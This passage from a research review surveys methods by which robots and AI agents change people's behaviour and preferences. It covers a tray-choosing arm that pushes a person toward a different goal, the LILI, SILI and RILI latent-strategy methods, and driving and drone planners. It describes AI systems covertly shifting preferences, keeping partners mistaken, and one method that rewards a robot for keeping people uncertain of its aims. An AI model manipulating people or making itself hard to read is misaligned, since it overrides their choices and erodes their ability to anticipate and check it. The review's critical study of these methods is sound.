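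Simply exaggerating people's errors is a serious alternative to using a planner that predicts what they will learn. Patton and colleagues found that doubling visual errors helped people learn to use a rotated cursor. For another group, they added a constant offset to the displayed path, equal to the average error each person had made at the start. This group reduced its error by 22.7 mm, compared with 17.5 mm for people who practised normally.

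Other researchers had planned exaggeration with much simpler models about two decades earlier. In *Accelerating motor adaptation by influencing neural computations*, Emken and Reinkensmeyer (2004) had people step while a robotic device pushed on the leg. The researchers strengthened the push on the first step only, by an amount calculated from an equation in which people correct each movement in proportion to their last error. The time constant of learning fell from 3.4 steps to 2, which means people removed about 39% of their remaining error with each step instead of about 25%.

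In a later version, the researchers fitted the learning model to each person. *Robot-enhanced motor learning* (Emken and Reinkensmeyer, 2005) reports that people then needed about 26% less time to learn to anticipate the force. The reduction was smaller than the model had predicted, probably because people's learning parameters changed during the experiment. The result is good evidence that planned exaggeration works on people, even when the learning model is much simpler than a transformer.

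*Error Fields* (Aghamohammadi, Bittmann and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the missing comparison. Twenty-two people learned an unfamiliar link between arm movements and a cursor. For one group, a robotic exoskeleton pushed people further off course in proportion to their error. For another, it pushed hardest on errors that the particular person had often made beforehand. A third group practised without any pushing. Personalized pushing reduced error by 80% more than proportional pushing, but its time constant was about three and a half times as long. These figures are rough because each group had only seven or eight people, but they suggest that information about the individual can matter, and that a better result by the end of training may mean slower learning.

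Exaggeration can also backfire. In *Haptic Error Modulation Outperforms Visual Error Amplification*, people learning a new way of walking improved less when a display magnified their errors than when they practised without it. The suggested explanation is that they didn't understand why they were doing so badly. A planner with a good model of learning should be able to avoid such cases, and this is probably the best argument for building one. Testing this would require comparing planned and fixed exaggeration on the same task.

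### A robot that changes which tray a person wants

In Tian and colleagues' other simulations, the person already understands how the arm moves, and θ stands for what they want. In one, they want to put an object in one of three trays and haven't noticed that only one has room, but the robot's sensors have detected this. In the other, they want to reach for a cup in a straight line, but the robot has information that such grasps tend to fail and that coming down from above works better.

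The robot's reward in the tray task is

r = −(x − θ*)ᵀQ(x − θ*) − uᵀRu − ‖u − u_H‖²

Here θ* is the position of the tray with room. The first term penalizes distance from it, the second penalizes effort, and the third penalizes changes to the person's command. The person's own goal, θ, doesn't appear, so the robot gets no reward for changing it.

The robot changes θ anyway, because θ determines what the person does next. While the person wants a full tray, the robot must either let the arm go there or keep overriding the person, and it is penalized for both. If the person comes to want the tray with room, the robot avoids both penalties.

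In a made-up example, a planner loses 1 point for each step it goes along with the person and 4 points for each step it overrides them. If it treats the person's goal as fixed, it will always go along with the person. But if it predicts that the person will switch trays after two steps of overriding, it will lose 8 points over those two steps and none afterward, so overriding is better whenever more than eight steps remain.

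The simulated robots behaved in much the same way. The robot that planned with the fitted rule intervened strongly at first, then needed to help less and performed the task better. The robot that assumed the person's goals were fixed intervened too weakly to change the person's mind, and eventually only carried out their commands.

How easily a goal changes depends on the learning rule. Tian and colleagues used gradient and Bayesian learners. Suppose a Bayesian learner is 80% sure they want the left tray and 20% sure they want the right one. The robot changes each command so that it is twice as likely to come from a person heading right as from one heading left. The odds in favor of the left tray start at 4 to 1. They fall to 2 to 1 after the first command and to even after the second, and after the third they are 2 to 1 in favor of the right tray.

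This person treats the arm's movement as evidence of what they want, even though the robot produced half of it. Someone who could feel the robot pulling would have less reason to make that inference. The rule also does not depend on whether a tray has room, so the same series of commands would have shifted their preference just as easily from the empty tray to a full one.

These simulations involved no real people. The joystick experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues shows that people sometimes adopt a robot's goal, but it doesn't show that they do so by this rule.

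### Who decides which tray is right

Tian and colleagues state that they assume "the robot knows best". In the teaching experiments, θ* was the arm's physics, which an engineer can measure, but in the tray task it is a goal that the designers supply. If a sensor wrongly reports that a tray is full, or if the person chose the full tray because they are about to empty it, the planner will still act to change their mind.

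Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this problem in general. (Dragan is an author of both papers.) They define an MDP in which a person's preferences are part of the state and an AI system's actions can change them. They call a fixed standard like θ* a "privileged reward" and point out that someone must make a value judgment to choose it.

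In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later showing at +100. After three showings the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the ratings Bob gives at the time will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Most people would call this manipulation, but the same numbers could apply to someone who hates their first week of exercise and then comes to love it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not determine which of a person's preferences should count.

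The paper compares eight possible standards, including the person's initial preferences, their final ones and their preferences at each moment. All eight have flaws, as some reward undesirable influence and others are so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. For instance, the tray robot succeeds when judged by the person's final preferences, but it would also succeed if it had persuaded them to want a full tray.

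The same paper contains much of the reply. Carroll and colleagues argue that some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, exist to influence people, so a ban on all influence would rule out their main benefit. They propose calling a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward according to preferences θ. The condition requires every version of the person, before and after the influence, to rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing.

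Whether the tray robot passes depends on what the person's preferences are about. The table gives 1 point for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. "Doing nothing" means the arm follows the person's commands to the full tray.

| | Doing nothing | Redirecting the person |
|---|---|---|
| The tray itself matters, and the person wants the full one | 1 | 0 |
| The tray itself matters, and the person wants the one with room | 0 | 1 |
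| Only a safe place for the object matters | 0 | 1 |

The robot passes the test if the person only cares about a safe place for the object, but fails if the tray itself matters, because the person who wants the full tray would have preferred the robot to do nothing. Tian and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that the person's reward could stay fixed while only their subgoals change.

Psychological research gives some support to this second reading. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) separate practical goals, which people value as a means to something else, from longer-term commitments and values. They cite research showing that people often keep a goal while switching freely between ways of reaching it. People who choose a tray or a path to a cup are usually choosing a means to a goal.

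The robot, however, cannot determine whether this is true in a particular case. Tian and colleagues expect that robots will often not represent the difference between goals and subgoals. The obvious remedy is to tell the person that the tray is full. They will switch if they only wanted a safe place, and can keep to their choice if they had another reason. The simulated robot could only push and had no way to give the person this information.

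Carroll and colleagues also argue that leaving influence out of the model does not solve the problem, because most systems that interact with people will affect their preferences anyway. This argument applies only partly here, because the robot that assumed fixed goals ended up doing as the person asked and so was the less intrusive of the two in the simulation. The argument is stronger for systems that learn from real users' responses. These systems can learn by trial and error to change people in ways that bring more reward, even if no one has modelled that possibility.

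The test for unambiguous desirability also has a practical weakness, which is that doing nothing always passes. Kanwal and Tran point this out and expect the test to lead to inaction in many real situations, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. In the tray task, inaction would mean staying out of the way while someone drops an object into a full tray.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) lists robots whose feedback steers users towards externally defined norms as an example of possible manipulation. It describes the risk as greatest in long-term interactions, where influence can accumulate. Tian and colleagues' participants spent only a few minutes with each version of the arm.

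## Partners whose strategy shifts between encounters

The models so far all specify what changes in the person, whether trust, a payoff matrix, or a belief about an arm's lag. In another group of methods, the robot meets a partner repeatedly, and a neural network compresses whatever helps predict the partner's next behavior into a short list of numbers, so the designer doesn't have to specify in advance what changes.

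Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, proposed a method of this kind, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent). Their example is a self-driving car that tries to slow the driver behind it before roadworks. The first time it brakes, the driver brakes too. If there was no visible reason to brake, the driver may overtake the next time they meet. LILI treats "follow" and "overtake" as strategies. A strategy z stays the same throughout an encounter and can change before the next one:

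z(i+1) ~ f(z(i), τ(i))

The index i counts encounters, and τ(i) is the robot's record of its observations, actions and rewards at every step of encounter i. The rule f resembles the learning dynamics of earlier sections, but z describes how the partner will act rather than what the partner believes.

### Learning strategies without labels

The robot never observes z, so no correct answers are available for training. Xie and colleagues get round this with a pair of small neural networks. The encoder E turns the record of the last encounter into eight numbers, which serve as the predicted strategy for the next one. The decoder receives these eight numbers, along with the robot's state s and action a at some moment in the new encounter, and predicts the next state and the reward r. Training adjusts both networks to

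maximize Σ log p(s(t+1), r(t) | s(t), a(t), z(i)), where z(i) = E(τ(i−1))

The sum runs over every step of every encounter after the first. The decoder can get information about the previous encounter only through the eight numbers. If the partner's next move depends on where the robot finished last time, predictions improve when the numbers encode that position, so training tends to make them encode it.

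A third network, the policy, chooses the robot's actions from s and z. It learns by trial and error to maximize

Σ γ^i × (expected total reward in encounter i)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later encounters count for less. This sum is what produces influence. A robot that maximized only the current encounter's reward would simply react to the predicted strategy. Once later encounters count, the robot can gain by accepting less now if that leads the partner to a strategy that pays more. Nothing in the objective mentions influence.

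In a simulated chase, the robot has to reach a hidden target on a circle. If the robot finishes inside the circle, the target moves a short way clockwise before the next encounter, and if it finishes outside, the target moves counterclockwise. When the robot optimized only for the current encounter, it learned to get as close to the target as possible. With the full objective, it learned to stop short or overshoot, which kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point, where it was easy to reach.

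Xie and colleagues also made the simulated target, a very regular partner, harder to predict. With random variation as large as the target's average step, the robot's average reward fell from −0.72 to about −1.7, still far better than the −5.0 of a robot that learned no strategies. Longer memories in the target lowered the reward more. When the target responded to where the robot had finished in most of the last 11 encounters, the reward was −4.5, close to the −5.2 of the robot that learned no strategies. Xie and colleagues expect people to rely on short histories, citing the same idea of bounded rationality that limits memory in the table-turning model. That may be truer of someone reacting to the last merge than of someone whose trust has built up over months.

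### Air hockey

For a physical test, Xie and colleagues had two robot arms play air hockey. One arm shot the puck to the left, middle or right, and the other tried to block it. The blocker could see how far down the table the puck was but not its sideways position, so it had to anticipate the shot. It lost reward in proportion to its sideways distance from the puck, gained 1 point for a block, and gained 1 more if the block was on the left.

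The striker aimed away from where the blocker had last been. For example, if a shot down the middle ended up to the left of the blocker's paddle, the next shot went left. If a shot on the left ended up to the left of the paddle, the next went down the middle. A blocker that always stopped its paddle slightly to the right of the puck would therefore face alternating left and middle shots. Half the shots would then go left, the most any blocker could achieve, because this striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

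A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots. A standard reinforcement learner that did not model the striker's strategy specialized in one side of the table and stopped 44%. LILI stopped 91% of the last 100 shots. It also drew 41% of shots to the left, about halfway between an even split and the maximum. A version of LILI trained to maximize reward only within the current encounter faced an even split and averaged a reward of 1.0 per shot, compared with 1.15 for the full method. Most of LILI's advantage over the standard learner therefore came from predicting the striker, and only a little came from influencing it.

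Xie and colleagues had planned a study with at least ten people, but pandemic restrictions left time only for a pilot. One expert player took 40 shots against each of two blockers, aiming away from where the last shot was blocked, as the robot striker had. LILI without influence blocked 29 shots, and the standard learner blocked 18.

The influencing version was too brittle to include in this comparison. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed more often when a person's shots were imperfect. The striker's rule probably explains this, because a paddle has to be off-center to control where the next shot goes. If so, the robot had learned to exploit a regularity in its training partner that no person would reproduce exactly.

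### Keeping a partner still

A partner who keeps changing strategy is hard to learn about, because the robot must work out both how the partner changes and how to respond to each strategy. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, suggest that the robot make the partner easier to predict. In their example, two volleyball players hesitate when a ball falls between them. If one always steps back, the other learns to go for the ball, and the hesitation stops.

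Their method, SILI, keeps LILI's general structure and adds a penalty for changes in the partner's strategy:

R = (1 − β)·R_task − β·d(z(i), z(i−1))

R_task is the ordinary reward, β sets the weight on stability, and d measures how much the predicted strategy has changed. In most tests, the network sorted strategies into categories, and d was 1 if the category changed and 0 otherwise. Distances between continuous codes were usually too noisy to guide learning well.

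Whether the robot should keep a partner's strategy fixed depends on how well it can predict a changing one. Suppose a partner whose strategy stays the same is worth 8 points per encounter, and a partner whose strategy changes is worth 10 if the robot predicts the change and nothing if it doesn't. On task reward alone, adapting to a changing partner is better only if more than 80% of predictions are right, which is unlikely early in training. With β at 0.5, the penalty raises this threshold to 90%. With β above two-thirds, the robot would keep the partner's strategy fixed even if it could predict every change.

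Wang and colleagues also give a condition under which stabilizing the partner should not reduce the robot's long-run reward. The robot must be able to keep the partner at a strategy whose best response earns at least as much as the best response to any other strategy. The made-up example fails this condition because 8 is less than 10, so a robot that eventually predicts well should stop stabilizing its partner. With a fixed β, it may never stop. Wang and colleagues found that it can help to change β during training so that the robot learns first to stabilize the partner and then to do the task.

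SILI was tested in seven simulated tasks. In a driving task, it learned to pass on the left early enough for the other car to move right next time, and it was the only method to avoid every collision. In one version of the circle game, the robot started near two targets that it couldn't keep in place and farther from one that it could. SILI kept the far target in place, while the other methods pursued the near ones. In some of the other tasks, a robot that could see its partner's strategy did equally well without keeping that strategy stable, so stability helped there only by making up for what the robot couldn't see.

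The clearest advantage came in a task where a speaker tells the robot which of three places to go to, in a code the robot must learn. The code has a 50% chance of changing unless the robot passes close to the speaker. This detour lowers the robot's reward at first and raises it only after the robot has learned the code. SILI began making the detour after about 250 encounters and ended up with the highest reward of any method. LILI first made it after about 1,250 encounters, but its reward fell and it stopped. Rewarding a robot directly for stability can therefore sustain its influence on a partner until that influence raises its task reward.

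No people took part, and every simulated partner followed a rule that let the robot keep the partner's strategy from changing. With people, the stability reward would also penalize the robot while a person is learning, because learning changes what the person does. For example, the robot in the first section secretly compensates for its arm's lag, so the person keeps pointing straight at the target and stays perfectly stable. A robot that taught the person to allow for the lag would be penalized until the person had finished learning.

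### Partners who follow different rules

LILI and SILI both learn a single rule for how partners change strategy. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) drops the assumption that one rule fits every partner. In its main example, a robot pushes four colored blocks across a table and a person stacks them. Some people put the nearest block at the bottom and others put it at the top. The robot is rewarded for a particular tower, and an arrangement that gets one person to build it would get the other to build it upside down.

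RILI's encoder receives the last four encounters instead of one, which gives it a chance to detect the rule the current partner follows. Its decoder predicts only the robot's rewards. In each of three simulations (the circle game, driving, and reaching with an arm), the robot trained with three partners, one of whom ignored it completely. After each encounter, there was a 1% chance that the partner would change without warning. RILI earned a higher average reward across the three partners than LILI, SILI and the standard learner.

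A new partner with an unfamiliar rule would normally require a lot of retraining. RILI-Transfer avoids much of this by keeping the policy fixed and retraining only the encoder and decoder. It takes 10 to 80 varied movements the robot has already learned, uses the decoder to predict the reward for each with the new partner, and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. For example, a simulated car that had learned to pass on the right with an earlier partner reused that maneuver when a new partner kept merging to the left.

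In the user study, 18 people each built 35 towers with a real robot arm, without being told which tower the robot was aiming for. Parekh and colleagues worried that everyone would build from the bottom up, so they told six people to build from the top down, six from the middle out, and six from the ends in. The robot had trained with simulated builders who used the first two rules but not the third. Half the participants worked with RILI-Transfer and half with SILI.

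RILI-Transfer ended with higher rewards than SILI for all three rules. It spaced the blocks out, which made the intended order clear, while SILI often left all four at similar distances, so people stacked them roughly at random. The difference over the last five towers was significant (F(1,88) = 72.06, p < 0.001), but the 88 degrees of freedom correspond to treating 90 towers as separate observations, when they came from only 18 people, three for each combination of method and rule. The p-value therefore overstates the evidence.

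The experiment also didn't test much of what RILI was designed for. Participants followed an assigned rule throughout, so the robot had to discover a fixed rule rather than keep up with a changing one. The robot did get people to build its tower, but they responded to the blocks according to their instructions, not anything they had learned about the robot.

### Tests with people

Three later papers provide more evidence from real users. Parekh and Losey (2022) extended RILI and tested it twice in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used recordings of people playing together as training data in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that adapts to its partner's strategy without trying to change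 it.

| Work | Training partners | People in the test | Was the method designed to influence them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Scripted robot | 1 | No, influence switched off |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated partners | None | – |
| Parekh and colleagues | Simulated builders | 18 | Yes |
| Parekh and Losey, tag | The players themselves | 22 | Yes |
| Parekh and Losey, blocks | Simulated partners | 11 | Yes |
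| Hong and colleagues | Recordings of pairs of people | 10 | Yes |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | Simulated players | 119 | No |

Parekh and Losey's version of RILI has separate codes for the partner's current strategy and for the rule by which it changes. It also gives the policy a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. In the game of tag, people hid on a circle and the robot tried to reach them. Parekh and Losey limited each move to a quarter of the circle because in early trials everyone had run to the opposite side. The robot started with no experience and kept learning from one player to the next, over 15,000 rounds. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI did.

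They also looked for influence by counting how often people hid in the half of the circle nearest the robot's starting point. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people did so significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. But 22 people played the 15,000 rounds, an average of about 680 each. If everyone played equally often, the last 1,000 rounds came from only two people, which is weak evidence that RILI can influence people in general.

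In the other study, the robot had to pick the same colored block as the person without seeing their choice. LILI made the safe choice, the middle block, 87% of the time. RILI matched more choices than LILI with 10 of the 11 people, after only 30 rounds with each. Two participants liked to copy the robot's previous choice, so with LILI they ended up picking the middle block too, which suggests that a robot can change what people do even when it predicts them badly.

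Parekh and Losey also derive a guarantee for new partners. If costs run from 0 to 1 and the robot has trained with N different rules, then with probability at least 1 − δ

average cost with new partners ≤ average cost in training + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

KL measures how far training has moved the robot's codes from their starting distribution. Even with KL at zero and δ at 0.05, the last term would be 0.49 for 10 rules and 0.26 for 40, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee also holds only if new partners come from the same distribution as the training partners, so training on simulated people guarantees nothing about real ones.

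Hong and colleagues make the related criticism that LILI's scripted partners behave much more simply than people. Their agent learned from recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a cooking game. In the recorded games, tomato soup earned double, and only one player in each pair knew this. The agent learned to block its partner when the partner went for onions, and to stop once the partner went for tomatoes. Unlike LILI, it could also update its estimate of the partner's strategy during an encounter.

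With ten human partners, this agent earned more than a version of LILI adapted to use recordings. Rewards were also much higher in the last 100 of 400 time steps than in the first 100, partly because nobody can deliver a soup until the first pot has cooked. A control test gives stronger evidence that the agent influenced people. With a scripted partner that always took onions, all the methods earned about the same, so the agent's advantage with people probably came from changing how they behaved.

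The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* also plays a version of *Overcooked*. It sorts simulated players into types and keeps a weight for each type. After each of its partner's actions, it lowers the weights of types that predicted the action badly, then shares a small part of the total weight equally among all the types. If it shared 3% among three types, no weight could fall below 1%, so the agent could still recognize a partner who changed style. When the researchers swapped one simulated partner for another halfway through a game, a version without this sharing failed to adjust. In the online study, teams with the full agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of two comparison agents, although the full agent had never trained on human play.

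### Doing without beliefs

LILI and RILI suit situations that nobody knows how to describe in terms of beliefs, because they need only the robot's own observations, actions and rewards. Tian and colleagues had to assume that people plan in a particular way and, when studying physics, that people's goals were known.

These methods need many encounters, however. The table-turning robot could infer that a partner was stubborn after two refusals because its designers had given it a model with only one unknown number, while the tag-playing robot had thousands of rounds to learn how people hide. Training with simulated people reduces the number of encounters needed with real ones, but someone has to program the simulated people, which again requires a theory of how people behave. In RILI's tower study, that theory consisted of four building rules that the researchers thought would be intuitive.

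The codes also can't replace beliefs when the aim is to teach. One driver may yield to a self-driving car because they think it is dangerous, and another because they think it is courteous. If they yield in the same way, the network can give them the same code, although at least one may be wrong about the car. Tian and colleagues could reward their robot for bringing a person's belief θ closer to the arm's true physics θ*, because both were in the same units. A learned strategy has no true value to aim for, and its numbers can differ each time the network is trained.

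A designer can therefore reward the robot only for outcomes. The robot may then end up teaching its partner if a better-informed partner brings more reward, but it has an incentive to keep the partner mistaken if that brings more.

A model can add structure without returning to a full theory of the person. Mun and colleagues pair a driver's changing strategy with a more slowly changing belief about the self-driving car. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (September 2026) returns to a named hidden quantity, the person's goals, and has robots steer people into situations where their actions reveal more about those goals.

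## Drivers who stop yielding, and a model of why

LILI assumes that a partner always changes strategy by the same rule. Many planners for self-driving cars use a Stackelberg model, which allows for even less change. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested a car with this kind of planner on people who encountered it repeatedly.

The car's aim was to slow people down. Its reward at each step was

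r_R = −v_H − 10·(1 if the cars collide, otherwise 0)

where v_H is the speed of the person's car. The planner assumed that people wanted the highest possible score. Their score rose with their progress along the road, and a collision cost them 100 points, so the planner expected them to brake if the car merged in front of them.

Ten people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Everyone met the self-driving car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They first practiced without any self-driving cars until they reached expert-level scores, so improved steering is unlikely to explain later changes in their behavior.

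The car slowed people down at first, but they learned to get past it. Online participants, who chose from a menu, passed it more often in the last encounter than in the first (Z = −5.80, p < 0.001). This change was significant on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (p = 0.25), where people had rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. Participants with steering wheels also got further along the road in their last encounters than in their first (t(29) = −5.95, p < 0.001), and this change was significant in all three settings and clearest at the roundabout.

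Practising alone doesn't teach people to drive near another car, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to traffic in general. A comparison group that met an ordinary car 36 times would have helped separate the two explanations.

People took even more advantage of a cautious car in an online game described in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019). Each player approached a one-lane bridge 20 times while a self-driving car approached from the other side. Whichever car started closer had the right of way, but in one version the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a crash. Of the 18 people who played this version, 16 forced the self-driving car to give way at least once when it had the right of way. All 16 did so again, including one who called the car "completely submissive".

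An experienced driver might stop yielding because they expect the car to back off. Suppose a driver loses 20 points for yielding and 100 for crashing. If the driver thinks the car will back off with probability p, they expect to lose 100(1 − p) points on average by going ahead, which is less than 20 when p is above 0.8. A newcomer who thinks the car is as likely to crash as to back off will therefore yield, while someone who has seen it avoid every crash will go ahead.

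### Strategies and the rules behind them

In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues proposed a model in which people change at two speeds:

a_H(t) = π(s(t), z(t))

z(t+1) = g_s(s(t), a_R(t), a_H(t), z(t), φ(t))

φ(t+1) = g_l(s(t), a_R(t), a_H(t), φ(t))

Here s is the physical state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and z and φ are the strategy and the response rules from the first section. The strategy can change quickly, while the rules change slowly with the robot's conduct. (In Tian and colleagues' method, φ stood for the adjustable numbers in a learning rule, which the program fitted once. In this model φ belongs to the person and keeps changing.)

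One simulated driver, for example, normally responds to whatever the self-driving car does. If the car has merged in front of the driver in more than three of their last six encounters, the driver becomes aggressive, acting first and expecting the car to respond. A crash makes the driver defensive again.

Suppose there are no crashes and merging slows this driver only while they are defensive. If the car merges at every encounter, the driver slows in the first four and never again. If it merges at every other encounter, it never exceeds three merges in six, so the driver can keep slowing each time it merges. Over 60 encounters, merging every other time succeeds 30 times, while merging every time succeeds 4 times. A planner that treats φ as constant can't find the alternating plan.

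The full state is (s, z, φ). The model of the person supplies a_H, so only the robot's action remains to be chosen, and the interaction becomes a single-agent planning problem. This problem is a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP) because the robot observes s but not z or φ.

The reward depends only on s, so the robot gains nothing directly from changing a person's rules. It takes those rules into account because its planning horizon covers all the encounters. With N encounters of T steps each, the planner sums rewards over N·T steps, and a merge that makes the driver more aggressive later lowers that total.

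### What the earlier methods leave out

Sagheb and colleagues call the framework unified because they can derive earlier methods by simplifying parts of it. The table also includes their new approximation, which they tested with a drone.

| Method | Strategy z | Response rules φ | What the robot assumes about the hidden parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Changes quickly | Change slowly with the robot's conduct | It has to infer them, and may test the person to do so |
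| Stackelberg | The robot's planned actions, which the person knows in advance | None | Nothing is hidden |
| Learned strategies, such as LILI | A code that the network learns | Constant | It will know them at the next step |
| One-step approximation | The person's reward | The person's belief about the robot's reward | It will know them two steps from now |

Dropping φ and setting z equal to the robot's own plan gives the Stackelberg model. The robot knows its plan, so nothing is hidden and the MOMDP becomes an MDP in which the person chooses the best response to that plan. This also adds the assumption that people know what the robot is about to do, whereas in the full model they see only what it has already done.

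Learned-strategy methods such as LILI follow from keeping φ constant and using QMDP, a standard shortcut in which the robot plans as if it will learn everything hidden at the next step. The robot therefore has no reason to test the person. It estimates the person's current strategy and acts as if the estimate were correct. Parekh and Losey's version of RILI can adjust after its partner's rule has changed, but it doesn't predict how its own actions will change that rule.

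The framework is also hard to test because it is so general. Almost any change in behavior over time could count as a change in φ until someone specifies what φ is and how it changes. Sagheb and colleagues define φ for the simulated highway driver as whether the person acts first or second, but for the drone as a belief about the robot's aims. A successful experiment therefore supports its particular choice of φ more than it supports the framework.

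The simulations show that a planner can do worse by ignoring φ. Over 100 highway encounters with the driver described above, the full planner slowed the driver more than the Stackelberg car did, had fewer collisions and earned a higher reward. It also influenced simulated partners more often than Parekh and Losey's method did in a chase around a circle, a passing task and a reaching task with a robot arm, each with 50 simulated people. But all the simulated people followed scripted rules, and on the highway the planner's φ had the same two values as the driver's script. These simulations therefore can't show whether real people have anything like φ.

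### A reward for being hard to read

Solving the full model takes a lot of computation, so Sagheb and colleagues derived the one-step approximation for robots that must react quickly. It looks only one belief update ahead, and adds a term to the robot's reward:

R = Σ r_R(s) + λ·H(φ(t+1))

Here φ is the person's belief about what the robot is trying to do, H is the entropy of that belief after the next update, and λ sets how much the entropy counts. The robot therefore gets a higher reward when people are unsure of its aims. The reasoning is that people can't anticipate a robot and work around it if they can't tell what it is trying to do.

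This term measures the person's uncertainty about the robot, whereas the entropy in the first section measured the robot's uncertainty about the person. The planner benefits from increasing the person's uncertainty, while Tian and colleagues' teaching robot had the opposite incentive.

The entropy term is older than the framework. Sagheb and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as one of three ways to make a car less predictable. The other two were adding random noise to its actions and rewarding it for taking paths unlike its earlier ones. In that version, the person is unsure how much the robot cares about coordinating with them, for example whether it is trying to avoid collisions at all. They update their belief b after each encounter by

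b(i+1) ∝ b(i)·exp(R_R)

Each possible aim gains probability according to how well the robot's behavior would score if that were its aim.

To see what the entropy term does, suppose a person thinks a drone is either cautious or pushy and starts out 80% sure it is cautious. A cautious drone is three times as likely as a pushy one to make a cautious crossing, and the reverse holds for pushy crossings. If the drone ignores its task and chooses whatever leaves the person most uncertain, the first four crossings look like this, with entropy in bits:

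| Crossing | Person's belief that the drone is cautious | Entropy after a cautious crossing | Entropy after a pushy crossing | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.39 | 0.99 | Pushy |
| 2 | 57% | 0.72 | 0.89 | Pushy |
| 3 | 31% | 0.99 | 0.56 | Cautious |
| 4 | 57% | 0.72 | 0.89 | Pushy |

From the second crossing on, the drone alternates between the two. The person in the planner's model stays confused because they assume the drone has one fixed character. A real person might notice the alternation and predict every crossing correctly, while the planner still estimated that they were uncertain.

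Uncertainty is also only a rough substitute for influence. In the earlier example, a driver who thought the car had a 50% chance of backing off would yield, because going ahead made sense only above 80%. If the driver lost 60 points by yielding, instead of 20, the threshold would be 40% and the same driver would go ahead. The car would have the most influence over drivers who were certain that it never backs off. But their belief would have an entropy of zero, so the extra term would lead the car to avoid that reputation.

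The 2022 simulations give another reason to doubt that the entropy term works only by making drivers uncertain. Sagheb and colleagues paired each type of car with five types of simulated driver, and the car with the entropy term slowed all five more than the plain Stackelberg car or the noisy one did. One of these drivers gave the best response in the Stackelberg game. Two others imitated recordings of real people, one from their first four encounters with the car and the other from their last four. None of these three models includes a belief about the car's aims that the car could make less certain. The entropy term must have changed the car's driving in some other way that slowed them too, possibly by making it more aggressive.

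### Eleven people and a drone

Sagheb and colleagues tested the entropy term on 11 people who walked back and forth across a room, collecting blocks to build a tower. A drone flew across their path, and either the person or the drone had to give way. Ceiling cameras tracked the drone, and a waist sensor tracked the person. Each person made 25 crossings with a Stackelberg drone and 25 with one that used the entropy term. About half the participants started with the Stackelberg drone.

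The Stackelberg drone always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. From crossing to crossing, the other drone switched irregularly between backing off while the person was still far away and holding its course until they were much closer.

The researchers measured influence by how long the drone spent in reverse, since it doesn't have to back up when the driver yields. The Stackelberg drone spent significantly more time reversing (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). This test has the same weakness as the one in RILI's tower study, because it treats repeated crossings by 11 people as independent observations.

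The time the drone spends reversing also depends on its own rule. A drone that backs off only when someone is very close will reverse less, even if people walk the same way as before. Backing off early on other crossings adds reversing time, so the total depends partly on how often the drone used each style. Counting how often people stopped or changed course would have measured influence more directly.

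There is also little evidence that the Stackelberg drone lost influence over time. It reversed for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09, apparently from a one-sided test). The entropy drone may therefore have had its advantage from the start, which would make this study a weak test of whether unpredictability prevents people from adapting.

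The 2025 paper presents the same experiment as a test of the one-step approximation. The experiment shows that a controller of this kind can work, but it doesn't independently confirm the theory, because the drone came before the derivation.

### Twenty drivers and a car with random noise

To test the full planner, Sagheb and colleagues recruited 20 people with driving experience. Each person drove on a highway and through an intersection with three versions of the self-driving car. One version used the Stackelberg model, another used the same model with random noise added to its actions, and the third solved the two-level model almost exactly. Each person encountered each version 30 times in each setting, for a total of 180 trials per person, and the order varied.

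All three versions slowed people or made them yield at first. By the end, people had found ways to get past the Stackelberg car and the noisy car, but the full planner still slowed them on the highway and crossed the intersection ahead of them. Averaged over all the trials, people made significantly less progress with the full planner than with the other two, in both settings (p < 0.001). At the intersection, they had fewer collisions with the full planner than with the other two. On the highway, collisions with the full planner were about as common as with the noisy car (p = 0.87).

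The noisy car tested whether unpredictability would be enough, and it wasn't, at least in this form. People also rated the noisy car as more predictable than the full planner, which suggests that the noise did little to hide what the car would do. The noisy car's planner drew a new random error at every time step, and such errors mostly cancel out. The average of 100 independent errors is typically about a tenth the size of a single one. The car therefore probably weaved a little and then merged much as it always had.

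A stronger control would have randomized whole maneuvers, for example by tossing a coin before each encounter to decide whether to merge. Neither the driving study nor the drone study included one. A car that merged at random might keep much of its influence without any model of the person, just as the simulated driver never became aggressive with a car that merged every other time.

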